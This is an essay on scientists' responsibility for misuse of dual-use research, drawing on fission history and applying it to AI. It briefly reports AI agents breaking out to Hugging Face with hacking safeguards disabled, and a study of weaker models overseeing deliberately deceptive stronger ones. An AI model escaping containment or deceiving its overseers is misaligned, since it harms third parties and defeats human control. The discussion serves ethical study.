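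A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *C* the cost of a precaution, such as a delay, that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

American lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the neutron results private for a few months does 1 unit of harm and that a German atomic bomb would do 1,000. If the chance of that bomb is 10 percent, the expected harm is 100 units, a hundred times the harm of secrecy. Secrecy would be worthwhile even if the chance were 0.2 percent, because the expected harm would still be 2 units.

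But Fermi's 10 percent was only the chance of a chain reaction. Suppose that a chain reaction has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a bomb during the coming war, and that Germany has a one-in-ten chance of building it first. The probability of a German bomb is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the expected harm is 1 unit, equal to the harm from the delay. If secrecy would prevent only half of those German bombs, it would do more harm than good. So Rabi was right that 10 percent can be plenty, but how much it justifies depends on the probabilities of the later steps and on the harm the precaution does. It clearly justified waiting for one afternoon's experiment, but whether it justified more is harder to say.

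Douglas notes that there are ways to judge a risk other than multiplying probabilities by harms. That calculation seems to leave out whether the people in danger have agreed to the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver gives the passenger a chance to refuse, as any sane person would, whereas the people of Hiroshima had no say in what physicists in New York did in 1939.

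### Why fission prompted so little ethical reflection

Physicists thought of bombs almost as soon as they learned of fission in 1939. Philip Morrison, then a graduate student at Berkeley, recalled that his reaction was "Bombs." Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved that fission was impossible, but a colleague showed him the evidence hours later, and he was soon talking about explosives. A popular science magazine connected fission with explosives on 11 February. At the American Physical Society's meeting in April, physicists argued over whether an experiment could blow up miles of the landscape. Badash and colleagues searched the records of that year and found nobody at the meeting who raised a moral objection.

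One reason they give is that most physicists thought a bomb so difficult that the next generation would have to build it, if anyone did. Those who took the possibility more seriously were mainly afraid that Germany would get there first. Scientists also had no training in thinking about the social effects of their work, and their professional habits discouraged them from speculating beyond the data. There was no precedent for blaming anyone for fundamental research that other people had later put to evil uses. If scientists felt responsible at all, they felt it when basic research turned into applied research, and fission still looked like basic research.

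Badash and colleagues conclude that we would overestimate scientists' abilities if we expected them to have quickly explored the consequences of fission and weighed their own part in it. This conflicts with Douglas's view that close-knit research communities are unusually well placed to see such things. The evidence that Badash and colleagues collected mostly supports Douglas, since the physicists easily imagined a bomb but were not in the habit of asking what that meant for them.

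The researchers' best excuse is that they thought the risk was small, but this is also open to question. Feinberg counts misjudging a risk through haste, wilful blindness or bad judgement as a form of negligence. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". The size of the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford suggests that he was not far off. His mistake was to conclude that no country would make the effort, a political misjudgement that knowing more physics would not have corrected.

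### Could the test set fire to the air?

The physicists were much more careful about the danger that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Some of them raised it in 1942, three years before the first test. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

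The reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy to the hot gas faster than the gas lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, concluded that ignition was impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument at length in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They found that radiation losses would exceed the gains from fusion at any temperature, though they still recommended further work.

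Douglas considers this a model of responsible science. Only people immersed in the project could have thought of the danger or shown that it was nothing to worry about. It is a good example of her claim that scientists can't hand this duty to outsiders, but we learn less from it about misuse. Bethe was checking whether an accident could happen, and he could settle that from the physics of hot gases. He could not have calculated what Truman would do with a bomb that worked as designed. The scientists also had a strong reason to check, because the accident would have killed them along with everyone else.

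The episode has attracted legends. TIME suggested in 1945 that Fermi had bet on the test ending in worldwide disaster, and a reply in TIME's *Letters, Dec. 24, 1945* (1945) called this "completely false". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) repeats another story, that Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the project, supported the test because he and others put the chance of ignition below 3 in 100,000. The paper calls the story apocryphal, so it is odd that it draws a conclusion about Compton's reasons from it. The story usually comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, in which the figure is 3 in a million.

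Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, want AI researchers to attempt a similar calculation. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves. Their own contribution was to have AI models play games in which a weaker model tried to catch or contain a stronger one. With a large gap in general ability between the two, they estimate that the weaker model would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 percent of the time, depending on the game. (The highest figure is for judging a debate, where guessing would already succeed half the time.)

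Even a small risk matters if people take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, this chance falls below one half after seven generations. With *p* at 3 in 100,000, that would take about 23,000 generations.

The proposal is sensible, but the comparison with Bethe is generous. Bethe used well-tested physics and reached a definite answer. Engels and colleagues used simplified games in which they told the models to behave deceptively, and they say more realistic tests must come first. Expert estimates of the constant also vary widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton considers it so high that losing control is the default outcome. Amodei gave 10 to 20 percent in 2023. When experts differ this much,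 averaging their guesses can't replace a calculation. But by Rabi's reasoning, a researcher who can't rule out 10 percent has a reason to take precautions now. The constant also leaves out deliberate misuse, which depends on what people choose to do with AI that remains under control.

### When a whole field has not thought about misuse

The clearest case in AI of researchers who had not thought about misuse comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that used AI to search for new medicines. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that the researchers took up the question because a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited them to a security conference. They decided to find out whether someone could use their software to find harmful molecules instead.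 According to *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), the software generated the 40,000 candidate molecules that Senator Markey cited in six hours, and it predicted that some were at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

The researchers made none of the molecules their software designed, so the result does not show that a poisoner could have manufactured and used them. But the researchers, who were experts in toxicity and had spent years training software to avoid it, admitted that they had never considered misuse before the invitation, and they called themselves naive.

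Under Douglas's standard, whether the chemists were negligent depends partly on what their research community discusses. Urbina and colleagues pointed out that theirs was one small company among hundreds and asked how many of the others had considered misuse. If hardly any had, the company met the standard of its field. But a similar excuse failed in 1932, when the owners of two tugs that had sailed into a storm argued that few tugs carried the radios that would have warned them. Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may fall behind. By that reasoning, the chemists should probably have considered misuse. Their software already predicted how toxic a molecule would be, so the danger was far more specific than anything Hahn could have known about.

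Researchers who came later have less of an excuse, whatever one decides about the earlier ones. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" to everyone using AI to discover drugs. Anyone in that field who has not considered misuse since then has overlooked a warning that colleagues published in a leading journal.

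### Can ignorance excuse an AI researcher in 2026?

Staff at the leading AI companies can no longer plausibly claim general ignorance. These companies publish assessments of whether their own models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In 2023 many of the field's leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An employee who releases a model despite a danger described in the company's own report can't claim that nobody thought of it, and is reckless if the risk is unreasonable.

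A careful assessment that finds the risk acceptably low may also clear the employee, because it is what Douglas asks of scientists. Most people who work on a large model have to rely on colleagues for this assessment, as most people at Los Alamos relied on Bethe, but they should have some reason to trust it. The company that writes the assessment usually also wants to sell the model, and Feinberg lists hasty or wilfully blind assessment as a form of negligence.

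Researchers may still not know exactly how a harm will come about. OpenAI's engineers apparently did not know about the route to the internet that let their agents break into Hugging Face. This is a weak excuse, because they knew the safeguards against hacking were off and should therefore have checked for ways the agents could get out. A landowner who burns brush in a dry summer can be at fault for the damage without having predicted which neighbour's barn would catch fire.

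Ignorance is a better excuse for researchers whose work is further from the finished product. A university researcher who finds a way to train models slightly faster can foresee that criminals may eventually benefit, because everyone who uses AI will. But she learns about as little from this as Hahn did from Soddy's storehouse of explosives, since she can't infer any particular misuse or obvious precaution from it. Unlike Hahn, she knows what the technology can already do, so she can't say that the danger was unimaginable. She would have to argue that her own work adds too little to the danger to count as an unreasonable risk.

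## Does responsibility stop where other people's choices begin?

Thousands of people, from the physicists who counted neutrons to President Truman, made choices between Hahn's discovery and the deaths at Hiroshima. Hahn did not think their choices cleared him of responsibility. In the summer of 1945, the Allies were holding him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, where hidden microphones recorded their conversations. On 6 August, a British officer, whom Physics Today (1995) names as Rittner, told Hahn that the BBC had announced the use of an atomic bomb. According to Rittner's report, which appears in GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths because his discovery had made the bomb possible. He also said he had contemplated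 suicide when he first realized what the discovery might lead to.

Hahn's colleagues did little to absolve him. When the chemist Paul Harteck asked who was to blame, someone (the transcribers were not sure who) answered, "HAHN is to blame." Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist, called it dreadful of the Americans to have used the bomb. Werner Heisenberg replied that one could equally say it was the quickest way of ending the war, and Hahn said that this consoled him. Hahn was also thankful that Germany had not built a bomb. Earlier, he had taken comfort from the uranium-238 in natural uranium, which he thought made a bomb impossible, and he had once wanted to propose sinking all uranium in the ocean. These thoughts may have comforted him, but they don't affect whether he was responsible for the bombing.

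### Cause, blame and the unlocked door

The German philosopher Klaus Meyer-Abich thought Hahn was right to feel responsible. He wrote in 1988 that the atomic bomb was a direct result of basic research, so whoever contributed to the discovery of fission "is jointly responsible for the deaths of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". In *Research and Use of Nuclear Energy*, the historian Horst Kant (2022) quotes this with approval and credits Weizsäcker with the same observation in 1970.

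Weizsäcker's statement was milder. He said he had never understood scientists who complain of "misuse" when politicians or soldiers do something unwelcome with their results. In his view, science is responsible for the means it puts into other hands. If the political structure that receives those means can't help producing terrible effects with them, scientists should at least think about how to change that structure. He was describing a duty of science as a whole and did not blame any individual for the deaths.

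Meyer-Abich moves from causal to moral responsibility without giving a reason. His premise, that the bomb came from basic research, shows only that the discoverers helped cause it. Even "direct" is an overstatement, given how much further work the bomb required. If contributing to the discovery were enough for blame, the chemists who worked out how to separate barium from radium would share it. If Meyer-Abich meant only that the discoverers had to answer for what followed, for instance by warning people about it, his claim is much more plausible, but it no longer implies that they were guilty of anything.

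Hahn's guilt is still understandable. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and we would think worse of him if he shrugged it off. Agent-regret seems to fit Hahn's position in 1945 better than guilt, because he could not have foreseen the bomb when he found the barium.

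But Hahn's best excuse is his ignorance, and if he had known, it is much less clear that other people's later choices would have excused him. Lawyers traditionally hold that a second person's free and deliberate act breaks the chain between the first person's conduct and the harm, but they recognize exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, yet the court made the decorator pay, because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against by locking the door.

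The decorator's liability did not make the thief any less guilty. Similarly, holding Truman responsible for Hiroshima does not reduce the physicists' responsibility, though people sometimes argue as if there were a fixed amount to divide between them. Someone else's free choice protects a contributor from blame when the contributor had no good reason to expect it, or no reasonable way to guard against it. A physicist who knew in 1940 that he was writing about a bomb had good reason to expect that a government would want one.

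### Discovery and application

Many scientists have instead drawn the line of responsibility between discovering things and using them. Roger Guillemin, who won a Nobel Prize for work on hormones, objected when *Time* ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section. He said the subject was technology and engineering, and that the use or misuse of knowledge "is the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists".

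This is partly right, because a discoverer has less control than an inventor. The physicist Max von Laue reportedly said in 1941 that nobody makes an invention he doesn't want to make, but people can make discoveries they don't want. Hahn and Strassmann did not want to find barium and at first hardly believed it, whereas the designers at Los Alamos knew what they were trying to make and could have stopped. But the distinction between discovery and invention only roughly matches the one between innocent and risky work. When Frisch and Peierls worked out in 1940 that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would explode, they were discovering a fact about nature, and they knew it could be used to make a bomb.

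Oppenheimer is often quoted on the other side. "The physicists have known sin," he said in a 1947 lecture, later printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948). He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but would not by itself have troubled physicists so deeply. The physics of the bomb, he said, had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

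The rest of the lecture is closer to Guillemin's view. Oppenheimer said that no scientist can know what his research will eventually do for other people. He would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought this had always been ineffective and always would be. At worst, it gave them a pretext for meddling in matters they knew nothing about. A scientist's true responsibility, he said, was "to the integrity and vigor of his science". His claim that scientists cannot foresee the effects of their research fits Hahn in 1938 reasonably well, but it fits Oppenheimer poorly because, as director of Los Alamos, he knew quite well what his work would produce. The government had ordered it.

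### Bridgman's freedom and its price

Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, did not share his sense of sin. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," he told *Time* in 1948. "He put the facts there." The philosopher Mahmoud Jalloh shows in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024) that Bridgman's position went beyond this joke.

Bridgman, too, distinguished causal from moral responsibility. He took moral responsibility to be an obligation to ensure that society uses discoveries well. If scientists had such an obligation, society would have a right to demand that they fulfil it and to punish those who didn't, and Bridgman thought that no free society had that right. He wanted politicians to control atomic energy with the powers they already had. He also argued that society needs knowledge too badly to burden scientists with other duties.

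Heather Douglas, whose account of recklessness and negligence applies here, holds that becoming a scientist does not cancel the duties that everyone has. A new role usually adds duties, as when parents take on obligations to their children while keeping all their old ones. She asks scientists to take the kind of care we expect of drivers, though a scientist's mistakes can do far more harm. She does not ask them to guarantee good uses, as Bridgman feared. She accepts that taking such care may slow research.

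She warns that scientists would lose their freedom if they handed this duty to somebody else, because an overseer would have to follow the whole project. An ethics board can review a study of human subjects at a single stage, but new dangers turn up throughout a project. At Columbia in March 1939, such oversight would have meant an official in the laboratory with a say over which experiment to run next.

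This argument is convincing for laboratory accidents but less so for misuse. Other people can usually misuse a result only once they have it, so an outside body could review the decision to publish without supervising the research. Similarly, a regulator could examine a finished AI model before its release without supervising its training. Researchers would lose some autonomy, but much less than Douglas suggests.

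Jalloh defends Bridgman in a different way, by comparing science to chess. A chess player who chooses a weaker move to teach an opponent may be a good teacher, but to that extent he is failing as a chess player. Likewise, scientists as scientists should be guided only by the aim of understanding the world. This is a good rule for judging evidence, because whether fission releases neutrons does not depend on who might build a bomb. But other duties can override that aim, and Jalloh accepts that scientists have responsibilities outside science. Those responsibilities at least partly cover which experiments to run and whether to publish the results, so his defence would not have helped Fermi decide what to do in 1939.

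That defense also would not cover everything Bridgman did. During the war, he measured for Oppenheimer how uranium behaves under pressures of up to 100,000 atmospheres, and in the spring of 1945 he did the same for plutonium. Such work contributed to the design of the implosion bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Jalloh finds this consistent with Bridgman's principles, because he volunteered and nobody had imposed a social duty on him. But once he had volunteered to work on a weapon, he could no longer claim that he had only uncovered facts God had put there.

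### Four arguments for ignoring the uses of research

Thomas Douglas, the philosopher who defined the dual-use problem, has examined Guillemin's position most systematically. He calls it scientific isolationism, the view that people may make decisions about research without morally assessing how others are likely to use the results. He distinguishes it from the view that governments should leave scientists free. A scientist who is legally free to publish still has to decide whether she should, and much of what Bridgman offers is an argument against censorship, which doesn't settle that question.

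Douglas starts with the strongest version, Full Isolationism, the view that nobody, whether a scientist, a funder or a government, ever has to assess the likely uses of scientific knowledge. We don't accept this about other things that people can use well or badly. We expect an arms manufacturer to consider who is buying, and a company to do the same if its cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. The manufacturer may say that he doesn't intend any misuse and isn't directly responsible for it. That may weaken his duty, but few people think it removes it. Knowledge can also be used well or badly, so anyone who wants to exempt it has to give a reason, and Douglas considers four.

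The first is that knowledge is valuable in itself. He is willing to grant this, but it shows only that every discovery has some value, not that its uses are irrelevant. They would be irrelevant only if the value of knowledge overrode every other value, and in that case we should fund hospitals and schools only so far as they help science.

Another objection to holding researchers responsible for misuse is that they often can't tell what they will find, let alone what others will do with it. But misuse is clearly more likely when there is a known way to turn a result into a weapon and a known group that wants such weapons, so predicting uses isn't always futile. A more careful version of the objection is that prediction is too unreliable to be worth the effort. Douglas replies that a specialist agency could do most of the predicting and that simple rules of thumb take almost no effort. A government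 deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, and nobody thinks that this entitles it to ignore what the rebels might do.

The other two arguments support only a weaker version, Restricted Isolationism, which exempts individual researchers and research groups but not governments or the scientific community as a whole. One argument is that a single scientist who abstains changes nothing, because someone else will soon get the same result. Douglas doubts that this is true. He adds that people may have reason not to take part in a group's wrongdoing even if their own contribution makes no difference, as many believe about their carbon emissions.

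He finds the last argument the most promising. It appeals to a division of moral labour, in which different people look after different moral goals. A doctor, for example, does the best for each patient while somebody else decides how to share out the health budget. Similarly, scientists could pursue the truth while expert bodies watched for misuse. This would avoid duplicated effort and give the job to people who understand security as well as science. Such a body could also assess a whole type of research at once, so individual scientists wouldn't have to.

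But this arrangement excuses scientists only if the people responsible for assessing misuse do their job. In 2014 Douglas found that they mostly did not. Ethics committees reviewed how researchers treated their subjects, not what others might do with the findings, and few funders considered misuse. Even where the experts do their job well, it would be foolish to tell scientists never to consider misuse themselves. Requiring them to make a quick assessment in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe would take little of their time and might prevent a catastrophe.

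So the argument shows at most that scientists may ignore misuse in most cases. This doesn't help anyone who has a dual-use problem, because such problems normally arise only where the danger is clear and severe. A further difficulty, which Douglas doesn't press, is that a scientist can't know her project is among the harmless majority unless she has thought at least briefly about its uses. The drug designers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not done so for years.

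### What does it mean to share responsibility?

The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), argues that debates about AI focus too much on what researchers intended. Results pass from one setting to another, and nobody controls the whole route. Researchers influence which risks are foreseeable, funders and institutions influence what gets rewarded, and governments regulate particular uses, often late. He therefore asks who can notice a risk at each stage and whether they can act on it.

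This is useful, but if responsibility is spread over everyone, each person can assume that somebody else has dealt with it. The philosopher Vincenzo Politi (2024) is more hopeful. In *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, he argues that a research group can reconcile duties that conflict for an individual scientist, because its members differ and can take on different duties. That works only if the group makes sure that someone has taken on the duty to think about misuse.

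Seumas Miller, who contributed the chapter on moral responsibility and collective action to *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid 2013), has defended across his work the view that collective responsibility is joint responsibility. When several people act together for a shared end, each is responsible for the result together with the others. The responsibility doesn't belong to the group as an entity separate from its members, and it isn't divided into a small fraction for each of them. If five people steal a piano by carrying it out of a house together, each is jointly responsible for stealing the whole piano.

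The staff at Los Alamos worked together to produce a weapon, so a chemist who purified plutonium there is jointly responsible for it, even though no one could have built it alone. Hahn did not share that aim. He had worked in Berlin, years earlier, on a different problem. Meyer-Abich's phrase "jointly responsible" therefore fits the weapon builders much better than the people he applied it to.

People can also share a duty to prevent something. Physicists in 1939 could keep a result secret only if several laboratories cooperated, so no individual could fulfill the duty alone. Each could still be at fault for refusing to do his part when the others were willing. Similarly, an AI researcher who can't make her company safe by herself may have a duty to support colleagues who are trying to.

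### Four people who contribute to AI misuse

Four kinds of AI contributor differ in how far removed they are from a harm. The comparison below assumes that a person eventually misuses the technology, and excludes harm done by systems that no one directed.

| Contributor | Other people's choices before the harm | Nearest physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a general method | Developers adopt it; a company trains a model with it and releases the model; someone misuses the model | Hahn in December 1938 |
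| Trainer of a powerful model | Managers release it; someone misuses it | Fermi in December 1942 |
| Publisher of its weights | Someone downloads and misuses it | Joliot in April 1939 |
| Builder of a weapon system | Officials order its use; soldiers operate it | The designers at Los Alamos |

The eight Google researchers who in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, were trying to improve machine translation. They are about as far removed from a cyberattack in 2026 as Hahn was from the bombing of Hiroshima, and their ignorance excuses them nearly as well. A researcher who publishes a general method today knows much more about what AI can do. But several others still have to act before anyone comes to harm, and some of them, such as the company that trains the model, can test for dangers that the researcher can't see. She can reasonably rely on this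 division of moral labour as long as companies do run those tests and her method has no obvious special use in causing harm.

Training a powerful model is closer to building Fermi's reactor than to his neutron experiment, because it produces a working system and not just knowledge. The reactor and the model are also both dual-use. The match is imperfect because Fermi was working for a weapons programme, while most AI companies are trying to sell a general product. Their staff therefore share responsibility, in Miller's sense, for the model but not for a criminal's use of it, which they did not aim at. They can still be at fault for failing to take precautions. The trainers are the first people who can find out what the model can do, and an engineer who skips a safety test is at fault in much the same way as the decorator who left the door unlocked.

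A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and it can't take them back. Joliot couldn't take back his neutron count either, but his readers needed years of research and a huge industry before they could hurt anyone with it, while a person who downloads a model has something that already works. A misuser may still need skill, materials or equipment, but that doesn't mean anyone else is responsible for checking what he is doing. The publisher is often the last person in the chain who can be expected to look for danger, and so has the weakest grounds for saying that looking was someone else's job.

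The weapon builder is more closely tied to the deaths than the publisher is, even though more choices come between her work and the harm. Officials and soldiers both have to act before the weapon kills, but she built it for them to use. If she thinks the war is just, she can defend her work on that ground, as many at Los Alamos did, but not on the ground that a soldier fired the weapon.

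## Is it an excuse that someone else would have done it?

"Someone else would have done it" can mean three things. It can mean that a discovery is inevitable. It can mean that a particular rival, such as Nazi Germany, will make the discovery soon and use it badly. Or it can mean that a scientist is replaceable, so if she had not done the work, someone else would have, and little would have changed.

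Showing that someone would eventually have built a bomb takes different evidence from showing that a rival might build one first. A bomb might be inevitable by 1960 even if Germany had no chance of building one by 1944. People often appeal both to a rival and to their own replaceability, but these arguments conflict. A physicist who builds a bomb because Germany may be building one thinks her work matters enormously, while one who says someone else would have done it thinks hers hardly matters. The first is offering a justification, because she claims she was right to do the work, whereas the second is only offering an excuse.

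### How replaceable were the physicists?

The neutron experiments of March 1939 are the best evidence that someone else would have done the work. Joliot's team in Paris submitted its paper on the neutrons from fission about a week before the two teams at Columbia submitted theirs. If Fermi had refused to look for these neutrons at Columbia, physicists would still have learned about them from the Paris paper that spring.

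Joliot knew he was replaceable too. Sweet (2025) repeats Weart's explanation that Joliot published partly because competitors who published first might have eclipsed his team and made it harder to raise money for nuclear power. The physicist Patrick Blackett later thought Joliot would almost certainly have built the first reactor if Germany had not invaded France. Sweet is more cautious, because the team's 1939 patent filings contain nothing like a diagram of an actual reactor.

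Even the German and American reactor experiments kept pace with each other for a while. In the early summer of 1942, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago each built a pile, as physicists then called a reactor, that multiplied the neutrons they fed into it. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, place the two results within about two months of each other.

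Frisch and Peierls were much harder to replace. In early 1940 they worked out, apparently in a few days and without any official request, that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would produce an explosion. Joliot's team had filed a patent on a uranium explosive in May 1939, but it relied on slow neutrons. In May 1941 an American committee was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons, even though American scientists had attended British meetings on the subject. It took up fast neutrons only in July, sixteen months after Frisch and Peierls. In Germany, according to Popp and colleagues, nobody produced an equivalent analysis.

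If that sixteen-month gap had persisted, there would have been no American bomb before late 1946. The estimate is crude, since wartime projects can speed up or stall. But British work that grew out of the memorandum persuaded the American government to commit itself in 1941, so it is hard to believe that two other people would have had the same effect as soon.

James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, gave the best-known account of the bomb as inevitable. In a 1969 interview he recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable". He said that everybody would think of these ideas before long and some country would act on them. Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* describes how Chadwick was also asking the physicist G. I. Taylor that spring how powerful the blast would be.

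Chadwick was speaking 28 years later, when five countries had built such bombs, and hindsight may have made him more certain. He also claimed only that *some* country would build one. He didn't find this thought much of an excuse. He said he began taking sleeping pills that spring and didn't think he had missed a night since.

### Frisch and Peierls on the German threat

In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) gave the British government the classic argument for building a weapon because a rival might be building it too. They had no information that anyone else had thought of the bomb, but the theoretical data were all in print, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one. No shelter would protect people against it, and they thought the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take at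 least several months, so they argued that Britain should start at once rather than wait until it knew that Germany had succeeded, even if it did not intend to attack anyone with the bomb.

Frisch and Peierls warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and might therefore be unsuitable for Britain to use. They were defending the bomb as a deterrent, and their argument does not support bombing a country that has no nuclear weapons.

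They also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet seen the connection between separating isotopes and a bomb, and they wanted to keep the report secret for that reason. They suggested checking this by watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. The legal scholar Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, leaves out that possibility when he quotes the memorandum, and his conclusion that Britain had no option but to build is less careful than the original.

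One large error made the German threat look worse. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about a pound, less than a hundredth of the true figure for a bare sphere. They thought that with so little uranium to separate, a German plant could be small enough to escape notice. The real plants at Oak Ridge were among the largest industrial works in the world. Still, they could not have known this in March 1940, and they said that the critical size was their main uncertainty. Even a modest chance of a German monopoly was a good reason to begin, given what one would have meant.

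### What Germany had, and what the Allies knew

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In early 1942 the army's ordnance office concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian council. In a report that February, the office praised plutonium as an explosive, but Popp and colleagues found that the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, described no work towards producing it. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on uranium during the war, or about 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate. The electricity for one plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly twice that.

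The last German pile, in a cave at Haigerloch, held about 1.5 tons of uranium and had not sustained a chain reaction when Allied troops captured the town in April 1945. Fermi's 1942 graphite pile held more than 40 tons. German scientists had given up on graphite after measuring how many neutrons it absorbed, and the Haigerloch pile used heavy water as its moderator instead. Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) offers a fairer comparison with a later American heavy-water pile, which needed 2.8 tons of uranium, nearly twice what Haigerloch had.

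Historians disagree about how hard the Germans tried. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. The historian Mark Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. He thinks the German state never made the necessary industrial effort, but its scientists did what they could with the materials they had. According to an article in Physics World, Heisenberg's group also understood that a bomb would use fast neutrons and that plutonium would work. Whether or not they did, Germany ended the war with no working reactor and no significant quantity of separated uranium-235.

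Popp and colleagues allow that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. They rate the chance as very low, but it was enough to make the fear of a German bomb reasonable when Frisch and Peierls wrote. It is harder to say how long that fear stayed reasonable.

Some of the evidence was available early. Peierls read the German physics journals for the first few years of the war and found that the country's leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects, which they could hardly have done during a crash programme. He called his findings "reassuring". In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs, who was secretly working for the Soviet Union, again found little to alarm them. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed that German scientists had openly published measurements on uranium. This suggested that they were far behind,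 though he warned that it might be a deception.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project assumed that Germany was making a full effort to build a bomb, because they thought any other assumption would be "unsound and dangerous", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. This was a sensible planning rule in 1942, but a lack of evidence for such an effort could never count against it. By November 1944, the scientific head of the mission investigating the German programme had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

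The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the project's purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to using the bomb first, against Japan. Popp and colleagues point to the project's momentum and the continuing war in the Pacific. Ending that war sooner may have justified finishing the bomb, but this was a different justification, and anyone who had joined because of Hitler needed to consider it afresh.

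Fear of a rival can also help create the race people fear. In 1942 Heisenberg argued to German leaders that they should continue uranium research because the Americans were probably doing it. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine that the United States would have invested so much without credible reports of the German project. There was no German bomb for the American project to stop, and information that Fuchs and other spies passed on from the project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

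### How much difference does one abstention make?

Suppose two laboratories are working independently on a dangerous result and each has a 60 percent chance of getting it. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. If one laboratory abstains, the chance of success falls to 60 percent. Abstaining prevents the result in about a quarter of cases, so "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse.

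With ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.990 percent. If one abstains, it is 1 − 0.4⁹, or 99.974 percent. In general, with *n* laboratories that each have a chance *p* of success, one abstention lowers the total by

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which here is less than 0.02 percentage points. Yet if all ten abstained, the chance would fall to zero. Most of that fall comes at the very end. When eight of the ten have stopped, the remaining two still have an 84 percent chance between them.

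| Laboratories still working | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% |
| 9 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0% |

Even 0.02 percentage points may not be negligible. If the result would lead to a million deaths, one abstention among the ten laboratories prevents about 157 deaths on average, so it is wrong to say that abstaining changes nothing. Preventing those deaths is a good reason to abstain unless doing so has a comparably serious downside.

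The calculation also assumes that the laboratories succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. If every laboratory is missing the same idea, as everyone was missing the idea of a fast-neutron bomb in 1939, ten laboratories may be little more likely to succeed than one, and whoever supplies the idea makes a large difference. Laboratories also influence each other's decisions, since stopping publicly may persuade others to stop and carrying on gives them a reason to hurry.

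Abstaining can matter even when someone is certain to succeed eventually, because it can delay the result. Suppose each laboratory working alone would take four years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any given month. The average wait for the first success is then four years divided by the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the wait is two years, and it doubles to four if one abstains. With ten, the wait is about 146 days, and one abstention adds only about 16 days.

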